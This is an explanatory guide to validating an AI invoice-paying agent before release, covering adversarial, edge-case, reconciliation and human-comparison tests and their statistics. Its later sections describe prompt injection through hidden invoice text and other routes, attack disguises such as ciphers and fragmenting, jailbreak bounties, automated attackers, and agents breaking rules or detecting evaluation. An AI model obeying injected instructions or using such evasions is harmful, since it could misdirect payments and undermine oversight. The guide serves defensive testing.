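# Testing an AI system before release: adversarial tests, edge cases, reconciliation with existing records and comparison with human work

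## The four kinds of test and the question each answers

Before an organisation uses an AI system, it needs evidence that the system does what the work requires in the conditions in which it will run. Engineers call gathering this evidence validation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the purpose similarly, as providing evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while doing as little harm as possible. Four kinds of test supply such evidence, and each answers a different question.

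- Adversarial test: can someone make the system fail on purpose?
- Edge-case test: does it fail on legitimate cases that are rare or extreme?
- Reconciliation: do its outputs agree with what the organisation already knows?
- Human comparison: is it at least as good as what it would replace?

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company receives 200,000 supplier invoices a year. Clerks read each one, give it a cost code (the label that shows which budget to charge) and release the payment. They make at least one error on 4% of invoices, or 8,000 a year. The company wants to hand this work to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to write to the accounts and trigger bank transfers.

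A wrong cost code is a minor error, because an accountant can move the expense later. Paying the wrong party or the wrong amount is a severe error, because the money may never come back. The clerks' 4% includes both kinds of error.

### Validation, verification and monitoring

Quality engineers distinguish verification from validation, though people often use the words as synonyms. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing, takes its definitions of both terms from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management. Verification checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation checks that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Suppose the specification requires the agent to pay the total printed on each invoice. An agent that always does so passes verification. But it can fail validation, because the company owes less than the printed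 total when the supplier has issued a credit note, a document that cancels part of a bill.

This difference also affects who can do the checking. NIST points out that a model's developer knows the model well but seldom knows how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but lacks the developer's technical insight. A vendor can verify the invoice agent without the buyer's help, but either of them would need the company's own invoices, rules and suppliers to validate it. Neither idea began with AI. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983) has both words in its title.

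*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial operation. The paper gives several reasons why tests before release cannot replace it. Most such tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. A model may also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. The invoice agent also needs monitoring because suppliers redesign their invoices, so a result from March may no longer hold in October.

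### Where the tests come from and what they catch

In an adversarial test, also called red teaming, a person or another AI deliberately tries to make the system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The RAND Corporation later used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to work on the security of classified systems. An adversarial tester of the invoice agent might send a bill that looks like one from a regular supplier but says, in white text on a white background, that the supplier's bank account has changed. A clerk would see nothing odd, but the agent would read the hidden text and pay the fraudster.

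Experts disagree about how much an adversarial test should cover. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treat it as one part of ordinary software testing, which has been practised for more than four decades. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly look for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to question the whole project from its conception, including the people and the organisation around the model. Their argument is strong for a payment system, because a fraudster who can persuade an employee to change the supplier's bank details does not need to fool the agent.

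An edge case is a legitimate input or situation that is rare or extreme and that nobody designed to cause failure. The Kuwaiti dinar, for example, divides into 1,000 fils, so an honest supplier may bill 1,250.500 dinars. An agent that expects two decimal places could mistake the point for a thousands separator and pay 1,250,500. Software testers have long looked for such faults by choosing inputs at the limits of what a program should accept, because a substantial number of errors cluster there, according to O'Reilly's *Black Box—Basic Testing*. Rare timing can also cause failures. Spring and Bawa give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software could carry out operations in the wrong order. The flaw led to several deaths, and faults of that type are often hard to reproduce.

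Reconciliation comes from accounting. The tester compares each of the system's outputs with existing records, or with the outputs of an existing system, and explains every difference. Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice, the second time under a new reference number. The agent approves both copies because each looks valid by itself. The tester can find the error only by checking the ledger, which shows that the clerks paid the first copy three weeks ago.

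Organisations that replace accounting software have often gone further and run the old and new systems side by side. According to Nextgov's *With new financial management systems, speed is key* (2001), the body that set standards for US federal financial systems recommended this in 1995 but had turned against it by 2001. Parallel running was expensive, and when an agency had also reorganised its work, the two sets of results were hard to reconcile. The body's white paper also objected that the method tacitly assumes the old system is right. Similarly, a mismatch between the invoice agent and the ledger proves that at least one of them is wrong, but somebody still has to find out which.

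A human comparison measures the system against the people or process now doing the task. It is modelled on the clinical trial, and comparison with a placebo or a standard treatment is the essence of such a trial, according to *The Internet and Clinical Trials*. The landmark is the UK Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. The government could afford the drug for only 55 patients, and random allocation was both a fair way to share it out and a reliable way to learn whether it worked, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*. Chalmers (2013), in *The UK Medical Research Council and clinical trials, 1934-1960*, gives much of the credit for the Council's methods to its statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

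Assigning invoices at random makes the comparison fairer, as it does with patients in a clinical trial. If the agent gets the tidy electronic invoices and the clerks get the handwritten ones, the agent will look better than it is. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including those that nobody has thought of. A fair comparison can then show that an agent with high accuracy is still worse than the clerks. If the agent handles 95% of invoices correctly and the clerks handle 96%, then on 200,000 invoices a year the agent would make 10,000 errors and the clerks 8,000.

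### Error rates, samples and confidence intervals

An error rate is the share of cases that a system gets wrong. Testers can't measure it on next year's invoices, so they estimate it from a sample, a smaller set of cases that stands in for the rest. Which cases end up in the sample depends partly on chance. A confidence interval allows for this by giving a range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with the test results. The usual level is 95%, which means that if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

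Suppose the agent makes 20 errors on a random sample of 500 invoices. Its measured error rate is 4%, the same as the clerks', with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%. Over a full year, that is between roughly 5,200 and 12,200 wrong invoices, so the agent could be clearly better than the clerks or much worse. With 200 errors on 5,000 invoices, the measured rate is still 4%, but the interval narrows to about 3.5% to 4.6%.

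Perfect results need the same caution. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that each involved rerunning the code behind a published paper. One agent got all 39 right, but the 95% interval for its true accuracy still ran from 91.0% to 100%. An invoice agent with the same record on 39 invoices might have an error rate of 9%, more than double the clerks'.

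The interval accounts only for chance in which invoices were sampled. If every invoice in the sample dates from January, the sample can't show how the agent will perform during the rush at the end of the financial year. An error rate on ordinary invoices also doesn't predict how the agent will perform under attack, because attackers don't pick invoices at random and will reuse a trick that works.

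### Why one average score answers none of the questions

Vendors often present a system by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the system got right. An ordinary benchmark includes no attacker who adapts to the system. It checks answers against a key supplied by its builders, not against the company's ledger, and it doesn't compare the system with the company's clerks. It may include rare cases, but they barely affect the average. If one invoice in 1,000 is in a currency with three decimal places and the agent misreads every such invoice, its accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point while 200 payments a year go out in the wrong amount.

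An average accuracy score also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure the difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. A task's consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds in half the runs.

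For example, two invoice agents might both be right 96% of the time but differ in consistency. One fails every time on the same 4% of invoices, all of them credit notes. Its consistency is 1, and the company can send credit notes to a clerk instead. The other has a 4% chance of failing on any invoice. Its consistency is (2 × 0.96 − 1)², or about 0.85, and the company can't avoid the failures by sending one type of invoice to a clerk.

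The average also doesn't reflect severity, since a misplaced cost code and a payment to a stranger each count as one error. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In a simulated customer-service job, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent pay bills. Their twelve measures don't cover deliberate attacks, which the researchers put outside their scope.

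The benchmark itself may also be flawed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that only 53.4% came with a justification of why they were a valid measure of something important. Nadgir and colleagues checked the logs of agents on an earlier, 45-task version of their benchmark and found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and shortcuts in 20 that let an agent reach the answer without doing the work. These faults became visible only once agents were good enough to encounter them.

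In the same study, GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in one scaffold (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 51.3% in another. The score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together. A company that connects a well-known model to its own payment software is using a different combination, so the published score may not apply.

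A better benchmark would fix some of these faults, but Mansouri and Arai (2026) argue in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* that one limit remains however accurate the benchmark is. A benchmark can settle a decision, such as whether to release a system or hold it back, only if any two systems with the same recorded evidence call for the same decision. Suppose two invoice agents both score 96%, but one ignores hidden instructions and the other obeys them. The company should hold back the second, and the score alone isn't enough to identify it.

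Mansouri and Arai found many such pairs in real data. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity results for chemical compounds, they grouped compounds with identical results on seven laboratory tests and compared their results on an eighth, which stood for the decision. In 97.9% of the groups, the eighth result differed between compounds. This figure is not an estimate for AI agents, but the same reasoning applies in any field. Mansouri and Arai then measured the missing property directly wherever the existing evidence left the decision open. In repeated trials on held-out compounds, this cut wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%. The equivalent test for the invoice agent is to send it invoices with hidden instructions and check where it sends the money.

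## Writing the release claim, the pass marks and the sample sizes

The company can use a test to settle a release decision only if it has decided beforehand which results would be good enough. Before testing, the company has to write down what the agent should do, sort possible failures by severity, set a limit for each severity class and work out how many invoices the tests need.

### The release claim

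A release claim states what the system will do, for whom, under what conditions and with what error rates. Words like "safe" and "accurate" are too vague. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. A buyer can't tell from the word "safer" what those evaluations covered.

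| Part of the claim | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Read each supplier invoice, give it a cost code and pay the amount the company owes |
| Users | The accounts department; suppliers send invoices but have no authority to instruct the agent |
| Inputs | All 200,000 supplier invoices a year, electronic or scanned |
| Tools | Read and write access to the accounts, and permission to trigger bank transfers |
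| Exclusions | Payroll, taxes and staff expenses, which the agent passes to a clerk |
| Severe errors | On fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices |
| All errors | On no more than the clerks' 4% of invoices, plus a margin that the company fixes in advance |

The claim's wording determines what testers count as a failure. An agent that ignores a credit note violates the claim because the claim says "the amount the company owes". Obeying hidden text in an invoice also violates it, since suppliers have no authority to instruct the agent. The exclusions need testing too, so someone has to send the agent an expense form and check whether the form reaches a clerk.

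The release claim should name the exact model, scaffold and settings, because test results apply only to that combination. It should also state whether a person approves each payment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone who checks its work but not to act alone. The invoice agent pays without approval, so it needs the stricter standard for acting alone.

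### A pass mark for each class of failure

One way to handle severity is to give each failure a weight and add up the weights. Rabanser and colleagues do this in their safety score, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, so four tasks with a low-severity violation lower the score as much as one task with a high-severity violation. If the company scored its agent this way, four misplaced cost codes could count the same as one payment to a stranger, and an agent could offset such a payment by making fewer cost-code errors. Rabanser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

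With separate pass marks, the invoice agent must meet both the limit for severe errors and the limit for all errors, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. The severe limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow up to 200 severe errors a year. The company should base that limit on how much money it can afford to lose and how many severe errors its clerks make now. The limit for all errors depends on a comparison with the clerks, and the margin used is called a non-inferiority margin. Neither limit covers deliberate attacks.

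A pass mark should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, not to the measured rate. An agent that makes two severe errors on 3,000 invoices could have a true rate of about 2.1 in 1,000, or 420 severe errors a year, even though its measured rate of 0.67 in 1,000 looks like a pass.

### Published methods for planning a test

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft (AI 200-2, released in August 2026) describes how to design an evaluation around an organisation's own goals and has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the method's four stages, which would apply to the invoice agent roughly as follows.

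1. Articulate and organise: the company states what it needs to know, such as whether the agent pays the right party.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the tests.
3. Apply and measure: it runs them.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for the release decision.

The finished plan is the "TEVV-Athlon", which NIST describes as a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the invoice agent, an Event might be a batch of test invoices and a Block might hold data on severe errors.

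The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Marks, a risk consultant, fears that companies will turn the framework itself into a checklist. He suggests that managers ask what an evaluation did not test, a question that is easier to answer if the company wrote down its exclusions at the start. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

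A more detailed guide appeared in July 2026, when a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, has evaluators work in this order:

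1. Say why they are running the evaluation, and define exactly what they want to measure.
2. Select existing tests that measure it.
3. Design the protocol, meaning the full set of procedures, including prompts, settings and scoring.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluation is meant to measure.
5. Write the code, run small trials and then the full test, and keep complete logs.
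6. Look for bugs throughout, partly by reading the logs.

The guide is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests on language models. It doesn't cover agents, red teaming or how to build new tests, although it says many of its practices apply to agents. A company testing an invoice agent can follow the guide's order of work but will need other guidance for much of the content.

Both the network and the Princeton researchers refer to another NIST document, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. NIST introduced it in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a first draft open for comment until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and the network's July guide still linked to the draft. AI 800-2 is therefore best treated as provisional.

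### Recording the plan before the data arrive

Preregistration means committing to a plan before collecting data. The International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations, and recommends that evaluators review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the results report before setting up the model. The company's record should contain the release claim, the pass marks, the method for choosing invoices, the number of invoices and runs, the grading method and the point at which testing stops.

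The invoices used to improve the agent must also stay out of the final test. If engineers rewrite the agent's instructions after seeing its mistakes, the new version will probably do better on those same invoices than on fresh ones. The network calls this reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but it describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. The company could therefore tune on 500 invoices and keep 3,000 for the final test, instead of collecting the 10,000 to 15,000 in total that the percentages would require.

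### How many clean trials a severe-error limit needs

Suppose the agent's true severe-error rate is *p* and the testers run *n* independent trials. Each trial has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

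The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This limit is one-sided because only the upper end matters for a pass mark. For the 39 perfect runs in the study by Nadgir and colleagues, the exact limit is 7.4%, slightly below the 9% from the two-sided interval.

If one trial fails, the testers use the probability of at most one failure, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the last column of the table.

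| Severe-error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Stronger claims soon require impractically large samples. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose level 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. To show this by failure-free trials alone, the company would have to test 299,572 invoices, or about 18 months of its supply. Claims this strong need other support, such as a control that blocks the dangerous action.

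The company must choose between the two columns before testing. The longer test costs more but is less likely to reject a good agent. Suppose the agent's true rate of severe errors is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the pass mark. It has a 74% chance of making no severe errors in 2,995 trials, and a 92% chance of making at most one in 4,740 trials. Calculating these chances before choosing a sample size is a form of power analysis, which the International Network also recommends.

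Switching columns halfway through a test weakens the guarantee. Suppose the company plans 2,995 trials, sees one severe error and extends the test to 4,740. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension after a failure raises that chance again.

### Why related test items count for less

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few templates and generating many variants of each, with different names, dates and amounts. If the agent can't read a template's layout, it will probably fail on most of its variants, so the tenth variant adds much less information than the first.

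The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between results from the same template, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If the results of *m* variants of a template each have variance σ², the variance of their sum is *m*σ² plus ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. If the results were independent, the variance would be only *m*σ². The first variance divided by the second is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. The effective sample size is the total number of items divided by the design effect.

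With 300 templates, 10 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 3,000 test invoices give about as much information as 545 independent ones. If all 3,000 are free of severe errors, the upper limit on the severe-error rate is about 0.55%, which would mean up to 1,100 severe errors a year instead of 200. Generating more variants barely helps, because 300 templates with this correlation can never give more information than 300/0.5, or 600, independent invoices.

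Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is an approximation, and the correlation is hard to know. A test with no severe errors cannot show whether such errors cluster by template. The testers can estimate the correlation from minor errors and hope that severe ones cluster similarly, or they can assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, and count each template once.

A simple random sample of last year's invoices avoids the problem for any claim about those invoices, even if many of them come from the same suppliers, because each draw is independent. Templates are still useful for situations that the old invoices don't contain, but the company shouldn't count them as random invoices.

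### Why one run per item is not enough

Suppose the agent's answers vary between runs, and it fails on a certain invoice 10% of the time. A single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Five runs have a 41% chance of revealing it, and testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and say the NIST AI 800-2 draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The best number of runs per invoice depends on what the company wants to learn. If *B* is the variance in success rates between invoices and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same invoice, then the average measured over *n* invoices with *K* runs each has variance (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*. For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest when *K* is 1, so the company will learn most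 about the agent's average error rate by running as many different invoices as possible once each. But single runs can't separate *B* from *W*, so they can't show whether the agent fails on a predictable group of invoices. A sensible plan uses single runs on the large random sample and repeated runs on a smaller set that includes the most costly cases.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service job. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. Their twelve measures cover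 consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much faster than reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. So even a small edit to the invoice agent's instructions justifies rerunning part of the test.

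The agents' confidence ratings matter if the company wants to send doubtful invoices to a clerk. Average confidence matched average success more closely in recent models than in older ones. But on GAIA the ratings had not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and some of the newest models' ratings were worse. Such an agent's ratings may roughly reflect how often it fails without showing which invoices it got wrong, so the company can't rely on them to decide which invoices the clerk should check. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so an invoice agent could behave differently.

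### What statistical models add

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. The company needs to know generalised accuracy, because it already knows how to pay the invoices in its test set. The confidence interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it also allows for chance in which questions the test contains, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

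Averaging the scores and dividing their standard deviation by √*n* gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy, and running each question more times can narrow it. The researchers recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave similar estimates of accuracy with narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions, which evaluators have to check.

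Such a model also estimates the two sources of variance separately. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. If an invoice agent's results resembled those on the table questions, the company could search for the types of invoice that cause trouble. If they resembled those on the logic questions, it would do better to look for a way to check every payment.

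On a test of graduate-level science, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. This complicates the advice in Martin (2026), *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, to choose hard cases by human judgment. Martin warns that cases chosen because today's model fails them may reveal only that model's quirks. That makes sense for a test that developers will reuse on future models. But a company about to release a particular agent needs to know about that agent's quirks, so it should include both cases that people judge hard and cases that the agent fails, and keep them out of the random sample that measures the error rate.

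### Checking the grader

Each of the 3,000 results must be marked right or wrong. Martin recommends ordinary code where there are few possible answers, and a second AI model as the judge where many answers could be acceptable. Code can check the recipient and amount of a payment against the correct values. A judge may be useful for cost codes if an expense could reasonably belong to more than one budget. The judge should confirm or reject specific statements from a list instead of giving a score from 1 to 5, and it should not be the model under test.

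The International Network wants evaluators to compare an AI judge with human graders on a representative sample. Two people should first grade the sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements. If they often disagree, the instructions are probably unclear, and the judge can't be expected to do better. The testers should also give the judge some results twice, because inconsistent verdicts add noise to every measurement.

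Overall agreement with the human graders is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 4% of the results are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with the humans 96% of the time. The testers need to know the share of real errors that the judge catches and the share of correct results that it wrongly rejects. Suppose these are 80% and 1%. With a true error rate of 4%, the judge will reject 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 1% of the results, or 4.16%. That is close to the true error rate, but the judge has missed a fifth of the real errors, and almost a quarter of its rejections are false alarms.

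Missed errors also weaken the zero-failure bound. If a judge catches only 80% of severe errors, 2,995 trials with none reported support a limit of 1 in 800, and the company needs 3,744 trials to reach 1 in 1,000. The 80% is uncertain too, because a random sample of 500 results would contain only about 20 errors. If the judge caught 16 of them, the 95% interval for its true catch rate would run from 58% to 92%. The testers can narrow this interval by planting errors in copies of correct results, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

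The network suggests estimating the overall error rate with prediction-powered inference, which uses the human-graded sample to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of 5,000 results. In a random sample of 500 of those results, it rejects 27 while the human graders find 22 errors, so it overstates the error rate by one percentage point and the corrected estimate is 4%. The confidence interval must allow for chance in both the human-graded sample and the larger one.

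The humans and the judge can still agree on a wrong answer if both rely on a faulty answer key. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set. The agents' confidence ratings also looked better, because the faulty key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

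## Planning and running adversarial tests

A random sample of last year's invoices may contain no attacks at all, so the company has to make its own.

### Describing the attacker

Security engineers start with a threat model, a written description of who might attack a system, what they want, what access and budget they have, and what would count as success. The invoice agent could face at least four kinds of attacker.

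| Attacker | Goal | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | A payment to an account they control | Can email documents to the company, but sees only whether money arrives | Months of work and any AI model on the market |
| Dishonest supplier | Payment for goods never delivered | A genuine supplier record and a history of paid invoices | A few attempts, since discovery would end the contract |
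| Dishonest employee | A payment to an accomplice | Can edit supplier records and perhaps the agent's instructions | A few attempts, with inside knowledge |
| Saboteur | To stop the agent paying honest suppliers | Can email documents to the company | Thousands of cheap attempts |

The definition of success needs the most care, because testers and developers can otherwise disagree about whether the same attack succeeded. In 2026 Anthropic asked outside experts to attack its models' cybersecurity safeguards on 24 combinations of task and model. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, the experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported success on 11. Anthropic checked the logs and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic counted an attack as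 successful only if the protected model carried out every step, so it accepted two of the 11.

A criminal could use a second model as well, so Anthropic's definition measures how well the safeguards hold, not how much danger remains. The invoice company faces a similar choice. Suppose a tester steals a clerk's password and changes a supplier's bank details. The agent follows the records correctly and pays the new account, and the company loses the money. Before testing, the company should decide whether such a result counts against the agent or the payment process as a whole.

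Testers also have less time than attackers. 智东西 reports that Anthropic expects attackers to spend weeks or months looking for flaws after a release, while a developer has hours or days before it. The company testing the agent can make up for some of this by letting testers read the agent's instructions and logs, which a fraudster couldn't see. The testers will then find flaws sooner, but their success rate may overstate what an outsider could achieve in the same time.

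### Listing the routes into the agent

The agent reads text that strangers wrote, and language models can't always tell information from instructions. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness prompt injection. The hidden message about a new bank account is one example, but an invoice is not the only place to put such a message. The company should list every route by which outside text reaches the agent:

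- Invoices, including hidden text, file names and document properties
- Emails, including older messages quoted further down
- Supplier records, if suppliers fill in their own names and addresses
- Web pages, if the agent looks up a supplier's details
- Tool results, such as error messages from the bank or text from the software that reads scanned pages
- The agent's own notes, if it copies text from one document and reads it again later

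For each route, the testers record who can write to it and what the agent can do after reading it. They first test routes that strangers can write to and that can lead to a bank transfer. The agent's notes are easy to overlook because an instruction it copies into them in March may have no effect until May. Scanned invoices need separate tests because the harmful words may be inside a logo or stamp. Anthropic likewise treats images and audio as a distinct area of red teaming.

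Attackers can disguise an instruction, split it into parts that look harmless or give it a cover story. US and UK government testers used ciphers, swapped characters and broke harmful text into harmless-looking fragments to get past Anthropic's filters. They also built a system that strengthened weak attacks through repeated small changes. A fraudster might similarly change a supplier's contact name in one message, its address in the next and its bank account in a third.

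### Choosing the testers

| Tester | Best at finding | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, such as a fraud investigator | Attacks that would work in the real business | Scarce people's time | Technical tricks |
| Security specialist | Unexpected routes and flaws in the surrounding software | Scarce people's time | What an accountant would find suspicious |
| Public competition | Unusual ideas from many people | Prizes, and a safe copy of the system for strangers to attack | Attacks that need inside knowledge |
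| Automated attacker | Variations on an attack, in large numbers | Computing, and a model that is willing to attack | Strategies that only people think of |

Domain experts can judge whether an answer that looks dangerous would work in practice. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) drew on more than 150 hours of work by biosecurity experts. Anthropic later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The experts who tested that model reached mixed conclusions about the danger, so a company should consult more than one expert and record where they disagree.

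Human testers have become less productive as safeguards have improved. In one bug bounty, which paid outsiders for the flaws they reported, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking Anthropic's biological safeguards. They found a serious jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. In a cybersecurity test, two expert teams spent over 225 hours attacking two models and sent more than 42,000 requests. 智东西 reports that they found no universal jailbreak (one that works on many tasks with little change) in either model.

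A public competition brings in far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by leaking private data or carrying out forbidden financial transactions. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 (about one in 30) succeeded.

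The researchers then built a benchmark from the most effective attacks and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a fraudster could practise on a similar agent before sending the company anything. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't cover the agents on sale now.

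Automated attackers can now beat people on some tasks. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an entry from 19 October 2026 compares an automated system with the participants in bug bounties that ran between April and September. Both attacked three generations of safeguards against biological weapons with the same eight questions. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and safeguard and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

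Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. The 24 pairs reuse eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 unrelated tests would. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones.

Anthropic later named the system Anvil. It runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel, and each one adapts its requests to the target's replies. 智东西 describes another test, in which Anvil and human experts tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was mainly speed and coverage.

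Human testers still found strategies that Anvil didn't. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of biological attacks from human testers and Anvil into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of them, only the human testers used 18, and only Anvil used six, so a company relying only on Anvil would have missed a third of the strategies. Those unique to human testers were usually weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those unique to Anvil.

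A company may also struggle to obtain an automated attacker. 智东西 reports that when Anthropic left the normal safeguards on in the attacking model, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of its sessions. Fake invoices may set off fewer blocks than questions about weapons, but testers should still read the attacker's logs, because the results look the same whether the attacker refused to attack or the agent resisted.

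Automation also lets testers cover more cases. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, far more than a few experts could try by hand. For the invoice agent, a fraud investigator could set the goals, a security specialist could look for ways to reach them, and an automated attacker could try variations on whatever they find.

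### How independent outside evaluators are

A company that built or bought an agent has reasons to want it to pass its tests, so it may hire an outside evaluator. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

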